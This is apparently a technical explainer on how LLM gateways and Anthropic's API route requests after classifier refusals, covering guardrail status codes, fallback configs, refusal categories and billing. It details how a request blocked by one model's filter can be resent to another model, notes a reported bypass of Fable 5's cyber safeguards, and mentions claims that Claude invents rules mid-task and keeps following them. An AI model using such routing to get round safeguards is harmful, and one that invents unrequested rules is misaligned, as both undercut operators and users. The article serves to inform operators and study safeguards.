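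A caller can add a header to the request to get more routing details in the response, such as the requested model and the fallback attempts. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* calls this feature experimental and warns against building production tools on it, since fields may change or disappear without notice.

A request that fails at every model on the list is harder to diagnose. LiteLLM returns the first model's error with the later one added, while OpenRouter returns the last error. Suppose the vaccine assistant lists an OpenAI model on Azure and then Claude. Azure's filter blocks the question about autism, and Claude is over its rate limit. OpenRouter returns the rate-limit error, so the application waits as instructed and resends the question, which Azure's filter blocks again.

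## Portkey and LLM Gateway: filters the gateway itself runs

In LiteLLM and OpenRouter, a request usually moves to another model because a vendor or host refused it. Portkey and the product LLM Gateway can also move a request because of a filter that the operator or the gateway company runs. Portkey, a commercial gateway, can send a request to another vendor's model after the request fails its filter. LLM Gateway can classify a prompt before any host receives it, and exclude some hosts when it picks one.

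### Portkey's status-code rule

An operator controls Portkey through a "config", a block of settings that can contain an ordered list of targets. Portkey's basic fallback example lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and then Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the first target fails, Portkey tries the second. By default, it counts any status code outside the 200s as a failure.

This rule is broader than LiteLLM's or OpenRouter's. LiteLLM can keep a separate fallback list for content-policy errors, and OpenRouter returns malformed requests to the caller, but Portkey's default makes neither distinction. In one Portkey tutorial, the developer deliberately enters the name of a nonexistent OpenAI model, OpenAI returns a 404, and Claude answers instead. In a real application, a typo like that could go unnoticed for months because users would still get answers.

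The default also covers content-filter errors. Azure's filter returns a 400 error when it blocks a prompt, and according to Portkey's *Errors*, the gateway passes through hosts' own error codes. If Rota's vaccine assistant listed an Azure model and then Claude, and Azure's filter blocked the question about autism, the gateway would send the question to Claude, even though the operator's settings didn't mention refusals.

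Operators can narrow the rule with `on_status_codes`:

```
"strategy": {
  "mode": "fallback",
  "on_status_codes": [429, 503]
}
```

With this setting, Portkey switches targets when a host is rate-limiting or unavailable, and returns Azure's 400 to the application. Neither LiteLLM nor OpenRouter documents as direct a way to keep a backup for outages without also falling back on blocks. The setting is less useful for an operator who wants fallback on blocks but not on malformed requests or overlong prompts, because it matches only the status code, and adding 400 to the list covers all three.

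### Guardrails and two new status codes

Portkey calls its own filters guardrails. According to Portkey's *Guardrails*, it offers more than 20 fixed checks, such as whether a text matches a pattern or contains code, and others that use a language model to detect gibberish or attempts to override the operator's instructions. Operators can also connect their own filters or those of other companies. Each guardrail examines either the prompt or the answer, and each check passes or fails. Because some checks look only for things like patterns or code, a failure may have nothing to do with safety.

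A new guardrail has no effect on routing. Portkey runs it asynchronously, meaning alongside the call to the model, and only logs the result. If the operator turns this off, Portkey waits for the verdict and reports it as a status code, which depends on a second setting called deny:

| Result of the check | Deny off (the default) | Deny on |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 200 | 200 |
| Fail | 246, and the request goes ahead | 446, and Portkey stops the request |

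Portkey invented the codes 246 and 446, and no vendor sends them, so an operator reading the logs can tell a guardrail failure from a block by Azure, which appears as a 400. The default fallback rule acts on 446 but treats 246 as a success, so an operator who wants fallback on 246 has to list that code.

Portkey publishes a config for this fallback that lists both codes in `on_status_codes`, with OpenAI as the first target and Anthropic as the second. When a prompt fails the guardrail with deny on, Portkey sends the prompt only to Anthropic. With deny off, Portkey sends it to OpenAI and then, because the config lists 246, to Anthropic as well, so the operator presumably pays for two answers and gets one. A clinic that used a guardrail to keep patients' names away from OpenAI would need deny on.

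The published config's list of status codes also replaces the default rule, so an ordinary outage at OpenAI, with a status of 500 or 503, no longer triggers the backup. An operator who copies the config and wants the backup to cover outages too has to add those codes.

A guardrail can also let messages through when one of its checks is broken. In one of Portkey's sample responses, the guardrail's only check is an invalid pattern, a single asterisk. Portkey couldn't run the check and marked it as failed, but still passed the guardrail as a whole, probably because the check's `fail_on_error` field is set to false. If so, an operator who mistypes a pattern could have a guardrail that lets every message through, and would have to read the individual check results to find out.

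### The ten-word recipe

Portkey's tutorial on fallback includes a recipe for moving a request that a guardrail has blocked. It uses a word limit, which makes it easy to test with harmless text:

1. The developer creates a guardrail that fails any prompt of more than ten words, and turns deny on.
2. The developer writes a config with OpenAI first and Anthropic second, and puts the guardrail inside OpenAI's entry only.
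3. The developer sends a prompt that is too long. Portkey counts the words and stops the OpenAI attempt with a 446.
4. Portkey sends the prompt to Anthropic, whose entry has no guardrail, and Claude answers.

Portkey's log then shows a failed attempt at OpenAI and a successful one at Anthropic. This is slightly misleading because OpenAI never received the prompt. Counting refusals by vendor from such logs therefore requires excluding the 446s.

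Only the operator's own word limit stopped the request, so the fallback overrode no vendor's decision. The operator also chose where to send longer prompts, and Anthropic's safeguards applied just as they would have if the prompt had gone to Claude first. Portkey suggests the same method for sending filtered content to a model "better suited" to it, which has ordinary uses. For example, a hospital could send prompts that contain patients' names to a model on its own servers.

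In this recipe, a denied request can still reach a model, although Portkey describes it as killed and recommends the deny setting for moderation, regulatory compliance and security checks. A denied request returns status 446, and by default any status outside the 200s sends the request to the next target. The recipe attaches the guardrail only to the first target, so nothing checks the prompt again. An operator who added a compliance check to one target and a second target for outages could have the second model answer prompts that the check was supposed to stop. Limiting `on_status_codes` to outage codes prevents this.

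Portkey's own *Guardrails* example attaches the check to the whole config instead of one target. Portkey doesn't explain whether the check runs again before the second attempt. It probably doesn't, because the same prompt would presumably fail again, and the example is titled as a fallback to another model.

Guardrails also check only the last message in a conversation. If a patient's third question fails a check and the fourth passes, the backup model answers the third and the first model answers the fourth, working from a transcript that another vendor's model partly wrote.

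### Turning a successful response into a trigger

The default rule ignores failures that arrive with status 200. Portkey describes one from Anthropic, in which Claude is overloaded during a streamed request and the first piece of the stream can contain an `overloaded_error` despite the 200 status. The application then receives what looks like a successful response but contains no answer.

Portkey's solution is a guardrail on the output. The developer creates a check that looks for the error's text in the response, then sets 446 and 246 as fallback codes. When the check finds the text, Portkey assigns the response one of those codes, and the request falls back from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-4o. Portkey says this works "even when the status code is 200".

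The recipe's sample code streams the answer, but Portkey says elsewhere that output guardrails on streamed responses are "informational only" and trigger no fallback or retry. Portkey runs them after the stream has ended, when the user may already have read the whole answer. If that is right, the recipe fails in the situation it was written for. The printed config also omits the line that attaches the guardrail, although the text below it describes that line. The method is more likely to work for responses that aren't streamed, because Portkey can inspect them before returning them.

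Classifier refusals need the same method, because Anthropic also returns them with status 200 and Portkey's default rule passes the empty answer on. To trigger a fallback, the operator would need an output check that fails the empty answer. Portkey's recipe covers overloads, not refusals, and it isn't clear that every kind of check can read the `stop_reason` field as well as the answer's text. A minimum-length check would fail an empty answer, but it couldn't distinguish a refusal from any other blank response.

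Detecting a written refusal also requires an output check, and one of Portkey's samples happens to show why such a check is hard to write. A user asks when a flight from New York to Bengaluru lands, and the model replies that it's "unable to provide real-time flight information". The model is admitting a limitation, and no safeguard is involved. The reply passes Portkey's sample checks, which only count sentences and words. A check for the phrase "I'm unable to" would fail it and send the question to another model, which would probably have no flight data either.

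When a guardrail runs synchronously, Portkey adds a `hook_results` object to the response with the result of each check. In streamed responses, it hides the object unless the caller changes a header.

### LLM Gateway doesn't retry blocked requests

LLM Gateway treats a host's refusal as final. LLM Gateway's *Routing* explains that when a caller names a model but not a host, the gateway scores the hosts that serve the model, mainly on price, uptime and speed, and sends the request to the best one. If that host fails, the gateway tries up to two others by default. This is host failover, since the model stays the same.

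Server errors, timeouts, dropped connections and rate limits all trigger a retry. So do problems with the gateway's account at a host, such as a rejected credential. Invalid requests and "content filter responses" don't. LLM Gateway gives Azure's content filter responses as an example.

This looks deliberate. In an earlier announcement, *Automatic Retry & Fallback with Full Routing Transparency*, LLM Gateway ruled out retries on client errors (4xx) in general. It has since begun to retry several of them, including some with status 400, when the gateway or host caused the problem. It still lists content-filter blocks among the errors it does not retry.

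With this choice, a false positive can block a legitimate request that another host would have answered. For example, Azure's filter blocked the quotation system when a customer asked for a gas detection tube. If LLM Gateway had chosen Azure as the host, the application would have received the block, even if OpenAI served the same model and its checks would have allowed the question. Portkey's default rule would have sent the request to the next target.

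### Choosing a host before the request goes out

LLM Gateway's other approach acts earlier. Its changelog entry *Multi-Region Routing, Content Filters & More* announced built-in moderation that can block a flagged request, log it, or pass it through. The entry also lists "content filter routing", which automatically routes requests according to how a classifier has labelled their content, and "provider exclusion", which excludes hosts from "content-filtered requests".

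Together, these suggest that a classifier examines the prompt first. If it flags the prompt and the mode allows the request to continue, the gateway would remove certain hosts from the candidates and pick from the rest. The application would send one request and get one answer, without any host having to refuse first.

LLM Gateway doesn't name the excluded hosts in the changelog or explain how it chose them. It may exclude a host because the host runs a strict filter of its own, so sending it a flagged request would probably waste a call. In that case, the feature exists to get more requests answered. It may also exclude a host because flagged traffic could cause trouble for the gateway's account there, in which case the feature protects the gateway's relationship with its suppliers. Either way, if the caller has named a model, moving to another host changes which host's filter examines the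 prompt, but not what the vendor trained the model to decline.

The approach depends on the gateway's classifier predicting which requests a host will block. That classifier might well pass the gas detection tube request that Azure's filter blocked. The gateway would then leave Azure on the list, Azure would block the request, and no retry would follow. If the gateway's classifier wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the gateway drops some hosts that would have answered it.

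In the same changelog entry, LLM Gateway reports that it now properly classifies "sensitive content blocks" from ByteDance, a Chinese company whose models it offers. Before this fix, operators' records of those blocks were presumably wrong.

The company also has filters that don't change the route. LLM Gateway's *Moderations* describes a separate service that an application can call, for example to screen a prompt before sending it to a model. The service returns a verdict and a score for each category of harm, and the application decides what to do next. Customers on the Enterprise plan can also set up guardrails, which scan each request before it reaches the model. An organisation can choose whether to block a request that violates its rules, remove the offending content or only log a warning, and individual projects can replace the organisation's rules with their own.

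### When the moderation check is unavailable

If a filter that checks every request fails, the gateway can "fail open", letting requests through unchecked, or "fail closed", blocking them until the filter works again. If routing depends on the filter's result, failing open would also mean choosing a host as if the prompt were unflagged.

The changelog entry doesn't specify which of these LLM Gateway does. LLM Gateway states that a different classifier, which rates a request's difficulty when a customer uses "smart" model selection, fails open. If that classifier times out, the request goes to a fallback model the customer has configured, or to the cheapest suitable model on the customer's list. It would be risky to assume that moderation works the same way, because a missed moderation check could send a prompt to a host the operator meant to exclude, while a wrong difficulty rating wastes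 some money or lowers quality. Operators who rely on the feature can find out by asking the company, or by testing a self-hosted copy with the moderation service switched off.

### Whose policy decides

On Portkey, the status code usually identifies whose rule stopped a request. A 446 means the operator's guardrail stopped it, and a 400 from Azure with a content-filter code means Microsoft's filter did. The operator's fallback settings determine what happens next. The default rule treats both cases the same, though an operator might reasonably want to send a vendor's false positive to a second model but stop a request that fails a compliance check.

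Responsibility for LLM Gateway's filter is harder to assign. The operator may choose the mode, but LLM Gateway provides the classifier, and the company that trained it decided what it flags. LLM Gateway's separate moderation service uses OpenAI's `omni-moderation-latest` by default, but LLM Gateway doesn't state whether the automatic filter uses it too. If it does, OpenAI's categories could affect which host receives a prompt intended for Claude.

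LLM Gateway also applies rules that an individual request can't override. An organisation's compliance policies remove hosts and models before routing begins, and they apply to fallbacks as well as the first attempt. If no host satisfies the policies, the caller gets a 403. The company behind LLM Gateway can also restrict an organisation's access to a host or model, and the logs then record that the gateway skipped the host because of the restriction.

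When a Claude request includes an instruction to run Anthropic's server-side safety review, LLM Gateway considers only hosts that can forward that instruction. This rule also applies to retries, and routing preferences don't override it. If the caller specifies a host that can't forward the instruction, the request fails with a 400 error.

LLM Gateway went further in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, withdrawing the model from every customer. It cited "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, without giving details, and stopped serving the model through both Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. Requests for Claude Fable 5 returned a 410 error, and the gateway stopped choosing it as a fallback. The company recommended two other Claude models as replacements. A gateway that sends customers' requests through its own accounts is responsible to vendors for that traffic, so its customers can lose a model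 over a dispute they had no part in.

Customers could see that suspension, but an exclusion by the content filter may be less visible. LLM Gateway returns a list of routing attempts with each response, giving the host, status code and type of error. A host that the filter removed beforehand was never tried, so it would not appear in the list. The gateway's logs also record which hosts it considered and why it selected one, so someone with access to the logs is more likely to discover the exclusion than the application is.

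## Anthropic: fallback run by the vendor that refused

Anthropic runs a fallback for refusals by its own models, whereas LiteLLM, OpenRouter, Portkey and LLM Gateway handle refusals by other companies' models. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the company's API can run the same request on another Claude model and return that model's answer. Anthropic decides which models may take over and permits only its own.

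As of late November 2026, Anthropic lists six models whose classifiers can decline a request: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable is the public version of Anthropic's most capable line. With some safeguards lifted, the same underlying models are called Mythos and are available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are cheaper lines.

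### Refusal categories

Alongside the `stop_reason` marker, a Claude classifier refusal has a `stop_details` field that holds an explanation and a category. Anthropic may reword the explanation at any time, so it advises developers to display the text and base their code on the marker. There are five named categories:

| `category` | What the classifier suspects | Does Anthropic charge if the refusal comes before any output? |
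|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to get Claude's internal reasoning as answer text | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Something else that the usage policy restricts | No |

For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal. But developers can easily trigger that one by accident too. A developer who wants to check a model's logic might ask it to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes. The wording may be in a tool description that the developer has forgotten.

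The category can also be null when the refusal fits none of the named areas. A refusal by the model itself can carry the same `stop_reason` as a classifier's, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers. Operators who count refusals by category should therefore expect some they can't attribute.

### Three ways to retry

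Server-side fallback is the simplest of Anthropic's three methods. The application adds a `fallbacks` parameter to its request, and Anthropic's API makes the second attempt before it replies. The feature is in beta on Anthropic's own API and on the version Anthropic operates on Google Cloud.

The second method uses Anthropic's SDK, the code library developers use to call the API from Python and other languages. The developer gives the SDK a list of backup models once, and the SDK resends refused requests to them from the application. This works on any platform, including clouds that don't offer server-side fallback.

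The third is to write the retry by hand. The code checks for the marker, sends the same request to another model, and keeps using that model for the rest of the conversation, because the text that set off the classifier stays in the history.

Batch jobs need the third method or something similar. The batch service rejects any item that includes `fallbacks`, so the operator has to collect the items the model refused and resubmit them to another model.

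On the API, developers have to request fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that there is no account-wide switch, and that a "regenerate" button or a background worker often builds its own requests and omits the setting. If the model refuses one of these requests, the API returns the refusal without trying a backup model. Anthropic advises logging every refusal and every answer from a backup model, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge.

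In Anthropic's own apps, by contrast, automatic switching is on from the first time a user selects Fable, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When a switch happens, the app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a blocked message pauses the conversation instead. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same setting.

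This probably explains why the researchers who tested Fable 5 on biomedical questions through the API never saw the fallback they expected.

### One server-side fallback, from question to answer

Suppose Rota's vaccine assistant ran on Claude Fable 5 with `fallbacks` set to `"default"`, and the biology classifier wrongly flagged the question "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?"

Fable 5 produces no text. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends when Fable 5 refuses a request on biology grounds. Anthropic doesn't publish these recommendations for the API, but its apps use Opus 5 for biology, so the API presumably does too. The API then sends the patient's words and the operator's instructions to Opus 5 unchanged. The application makes one call and gets one response, which contains Opus 5's answer.

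Unlike OpenRouter's parameter of the same name, this fallback starts only after a classifier's refusal. If Fable 5 is overloaded or the operator has hit a rate limit, the application gets that error.

The response records the handoff. In Anthropic's sample, the category is `cyber` and the backup is Opus 4.8, though the "request" was only a greeting. The `model` field names Opus 4.8, and the content opens with a `fallback` block, followed by the reply that Opus wrote. The `usage.iterations` list then records both attempts:

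| Model | Type of entry | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | `message` | 535 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | `fallback_message` | 412 | 264 |

The `fallback` block marks where one model's output ends and the next model's begins. Its `trigger` field gives the reason for the switch, which neither OpenRouter's `model` field nor the counters in LiteLLM's spend log provide. Anthropic added `trigger` after its June version of the block, which named only the two models. Anthropic bills from the `usage.iterations` list. A user, such as a patient on the phone, doesn't learn of the switch unless the operator writes code to announce it.

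Anthropic can also recover when an answer is blocked partway through streaming, which OpenRouter does not do. The API closes the unfinished passage, inserts the `fallback` block and has the backup model continue from the text already sent. The backup receives only that text, not the first model's reasoning. If the application isn't streaming, the API drops the partial answer and the backup starts again.

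If the backup model is rate-limited or overloaded, the API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that names a model to try directly. An operator whose traffic often triggers refusals therefore needs enough capacity on the backup. If the backup's classifier also refuses the question and the list has no more models, the application gets the backup's refusal.

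After a successful fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. This lasts for about an hour and applies only to requests that also include `fallbacks`. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it is meant to avoid trying Fable 5 on every turn when it would almost certainly decline. For this purpose, the API stores the backup model's name and a hash, a short code calculated from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves.

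For the vaccine assistant, one false positive would thus move the rest of the call to Opus 5. If the patient next asked when the clinic opens, Opus 5 would answer that too. That response would have no `fallback` block because no model declined the question, so an operator who counts those blocks will undercount the answers that came from the backup. A `fallback_message` entry in `usage.iterations` reliably identifies them. Anthropic also calls the routing "best-effort", so a later turn may still go to Fable 5.

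### Letting Anthropic choose, or naming the models

Anthropic added the `"default"` setting on 24 July 2026. Under this setting, Anthropic chooses the backup by refusal category. It recommends no backup for some categories, so those refusals stand. For one of these, `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead. It doesn't publish a list of the other categories without a backup.

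Anthropic can change its recommended fallback models without any change to the operator's code. It has already done this in its apps, where Opus 4.8 was the fallback for Fable 5's biology questions at launch and Opus 5 had replaced it by August. This suits an operator who wants the best available backup, but is less suitable for a clinic that has checked one model's answers about vaccines and would now get another's.

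An operator in that position can name the backup models instead, up to three of them, and the API tries them in order. Each entry can change a few settings for its own attempt, such as the maximum length of the answer. The API rejects the whole request at the start if any named model doesn't support a feature that the request uses. It also rejects any model that Anthropic doesn't permit as a backup for the one that refused. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gives the permitted models:

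| Model that refused | Permitted backups |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 | Opus 5, Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | None for server-side fallback |

The list has room for three backups, but no model here is permitted more than two. Most backups are older than the model they replace, though Opus 5 came out after Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November and hasn't yet added it to these lists. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and its blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

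Anthropic doesn't describe any refusal categories that are exempt from fallback when an operator names the fallback models. A request refused for `reasoning_extraction` would therefore apparently go to the first model on the list, although under `"default"` the refusal would stand. An operator who names models would then be overriding part of Anthropic's recommendation, within limits that Anthropic still sets.

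Those limits apply only to Anthropic's API. A developer who writes the retry by hand can send the request to any vendor, and a gateway such as LiteLLM or Portkey will send it to another vendor if its configuration lists one. Anthropic influences that choice mainly through price.

### Fallback credit

Switching models partway through a long conversation normally costs extra because of prompt caching. Vendors keep a processed copy of the conversation's beginning so that the model doesn't have to read it again on each turn, and they charge much less for reading from this cache than for writing to it. Each model needs its own cache, so a model that takes over has to build a new one at the higher write price.

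According to Bricken and colleagues, a cache write costs 1.25 times the normal input price, or twice the normal price if the cache lasts an hour, and a cache read costs a tenth of the normal price. Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens. Moving a coding assistant's 100,000-token conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore cost about 63 cents for the cache write, compared with 5 cents to read the conversation from an existing Opus cache. Fallback credit refunds the difference.

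Server-side fallback and the SDK apply the credit themselves. A developer who writes the retry by hand opts in, and the refusal then includes a token to send back with the second request. The conditions are strict:

- The token expires five minutes after the refusal.
- The retry must go to a permitted backup, from the same organisation and workspace.
- The instructions, messages and tools must match the refused request exactly.

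A developer therefore loses the credit by rewording the blocked question before resending it or by sending it to another vendor. When the first model had already written part of an answer, the token can also let the backup model continue from that text, which Opus 4.8 doesn't normally permit. Refusals by Haiku 5.5 and refusals in batch jobs carry no credit. Amazon Bedrock has its own version with the same five-minute window, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*.

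### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic stopped charging for refusals with no output on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 launched, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. On 24 September, it began charging for them again in three categories (biology, model development and reasoning extraction), where it says it measures "low volumes of false positives". It has charged for refusals that interrupt an answer throughout this period. Since June, Anthropic has also counted refusals against the operator's rate limits.

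Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through, now pays for every failed attempt. In categories with few false positives, the charge should fall mostly on people doing this.

In Anthropic's sample response, Fable 5 read 535 tokens before the refusal. At $10 per million tokens, that attempt would cost about half a cent, on top of 0.9 cents for Opus 4.8's answer, but Anthropic doesn't charge for it because the sample is a `cyber` refusal. A biology classifier would have stopped the vaccine question, and Anthropic would charge for that refusal, so the operator would pay for both the mistaken refusal and the correct answer.

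Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. That scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design because they are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm. A chemist working on a new medicine could therefore have every request blocked and pay for each refusal, and none of those blocks would count as a false positive. The chemist can apply to one of Anthropic's verification programs for wider access.

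Anthropic also describes its evidence in two ways, as low *volumes* of false positives in its developer documentation and as the lowest false positive *rates* in its help pages. A category can have a low volume because few people ask about the subject, even if a large share of its blocks are wrong. Anthropic publishes neither number. However, the free categories suggest that the cyber classifier still makes too many mistakes for Anthropic to charge for its refusals.

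### The case for answering with a weaker model

Anthropic justifies passing refused requests to a weaker model of its own by saying that its newest classifiers guard against things only its strongest models can do. On the day Fable 5 launched, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In August Anthropic wrote more cautiously that Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and so can't give a malicious user as much help.

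Fallback also makes it practical for Anthropic to use classifiers that block so many requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get past it. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Plain refusals would leave every harmless request in the margin unanswered, including those that don't need the strongest model available, such as a patient's question about vaccines. With fallback, Opus answers most of them, which Anthropic calls "a far better experience" than an outright refusal.

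Anthropic's fallback is part of its safeguard. By contrast, when Claude declines a request and a gateway resends it to another vendor's model, nobody has checked whether that model can do what Anthropic was worried about.

The argument depends on a real gap in ability between the two models, and that gap varies. On Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmark, which tests whether models can find previously published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. A gap that small may be why Opus 5.5 isn't a permitted backup for Fable, though Anthropic doesn't explain its list. A backup that is too weak would give users poor answers. Anthropic has to keep choosing a model that is neither too capable nor too weak, which would explain why it reserves the choice for itself.

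The backup model, Opus 5, has its own safety classifiers, which can refuse a request that Fable 5 has already refused. Anthropic's help page advises users in that situation to edit the message, or to apply for verified access if they do defensive security work.

The argument fits two of the categories poorly. `frontier_llm` enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms, so the concern there is partly about competition. `reasoning_extraction` protects Fable 5's reasoning, which an Opus model can't reveal, so a fallback would seem safe. At launch, Anthropic did use Opus 4.8 to handle requests that looked like attempts to copy Fable 5. It now recommends no fallback for this category and doesn't give a reason, but Opus models also produce reasoning that Anthropic would want to protect.

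### Launch in June: a 5% figure and a hidden limit

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. Articles and forum posts tend to shorten this figure, but the exact wording matters. A session can contain dozens of requests, so the share of requests that fall back could be far below 5%. The figure is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about biology or network security. Anthropic described it as early data and didn't report how many of the flagged sessions were harmless.

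*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Fable 5 also refused nearly every question on RareBench. These results are compatible with Anthropic's average because a benchmark, unlike a typical user, concentrates on one subject. For a hospital or a security firm, though, the benchmark rates were a more useful guide to how often the model would refuse or fall back.

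When one of Anthropic's announced fallbacks ran, the apps showed a notice and the API returned a marker. For the first day or two, Anthropic also used a safeguard that users couldn't see. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions on some questions about language-model research could alter Claude's answer without informing the user. The restrictions were meant to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival systems, which Anthropic's terms already prohibited. After complaints, Anthropic withdrew the measure on 10 June and promised to notify users whenever it blocks or reroutes such a request.

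The `frontier_llm` category seems to have replaced the hidden limit. Bricken and colleagues list only three categories on launch day, for cybersecurity, biology and reasoning extraction, but Anthropic's documentation from later in June includes `frontier_llm` as a fourth. An operator whose machine-learning question hits this limit now gets a refusal with a reason, and can rephrase the question or try another model. Under the hidden limit, the operator got a worse answer and had no way to know why.

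The episode came up again in late November, when users accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus, who leads product and community communication at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to do this but acknowledged that hiding the June limits had been a mistake. He blamed some of the newer complaints on excessive caution, in which Claude invents rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. This behavior doesn't involve a classifier, so neither the marker nor a fallback would appear.

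### From the July classifier to Fable 5.2

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the report and concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It also found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same flaws. That fits Anthropic's account of the incident, but it is a little awkward because the system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

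The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cyber classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in the report more than 99% of the time. The company also acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not estimate the increase. The 5% figure predates the new classifier.

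By contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier. Over the summer, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it announced that, in its own testing, the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly go through. The update was meant to let through questions like Rota's about vaccines, though Anthropic doesn't mention vaccine misinformation specifically.

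The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and API first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until they did, the same question to the same model could presumably have triggered a fallback on one host but not on another. This is a small exception to the rule that switching hosts doesn't help with a vendor's own refusals.

Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, made 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The biology figure is the same as August's and may describe the same improvement rather than a further one. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. They could presumably switch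 vendors easily, so each false positive that Anthropic doesn't recover gives them a reason to.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing across Anthropic's apps, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

All these percentages come from Anthropic, which chose the test traffic and the units. The units were sessions in June, biology fallbacks in August, and blocks in November. The cuts since June are all relative, so they can't be combined into a current fallback rate, and it isn't known how far the July classifier had raised the rate before the cuts began. An operator can get a better number from its own logs by dividing the number of answers with a `fallback_message` entry by the total number of answers.

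## Vercel, Amazon Bedrock and Inspect: the same Claude refusal on other platforms

Anthropic can limit the choice of backup models only when its own API makes the second attempt. Many operators reach Claude through a gateway or a cloud platform, where someone else picks the next model. Suppose the vaccine assistant runs on Claude Fable 5, and the biology classifier wrongly declines "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" Every platform returns the same refusal, with status 200, no text and a `stop_reason` of `refusal`, but what happens next depends on the platform.

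### Vercel's notice of 1 July

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, also runs a gateway called AI Gateway. Its launch notice, *Claude Fable 5 now available on AI Gateway*, mentioned the classifiers but not fallback, and the sample code included no backup models.

The advice changed when Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, warned that "some routine tasks such as coding and debugging" might trigger the classifiers for a while, and advised customers to set model fallbacks so those requests would still get an answer. If Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5, the gateway tries each model on the customer's list in order. Zheng's sample list has Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 as backups.

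Both are Claude models, but Anthropic permits only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as backups for Fable 5. A developer who sent Zheng's list to Anthropic's own API would get an error. Sonnet is cheaper than Opus, so Anthropic probably wouldn't mind the substitution much, but it shows that Vercel doesn't follow Anthropic's list.

A classifier refusal is returned as a successful response, so a gateway has to check the `stop_reason` marker to act on it. Only Zheng's notice makes clear that Vercel's gateway does this. When Vercel announced model fallbacks, it said that any error could trigger one, such as a context limit, an unsupported input or an outage. Vercel's main documentation page, *Model Fallbacks*, is dated four weeks after Zheng's notice and describes backups for a model that "fails or is unavailable". In December, Vercel's *AI Gateway Provider Routing and Fallbacks* called the feature "failure-based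 routing". A customer who read only the documentation could reasonably add a backup for outages without realising that it will also answer refused requests, as can happen on OpenRouter.

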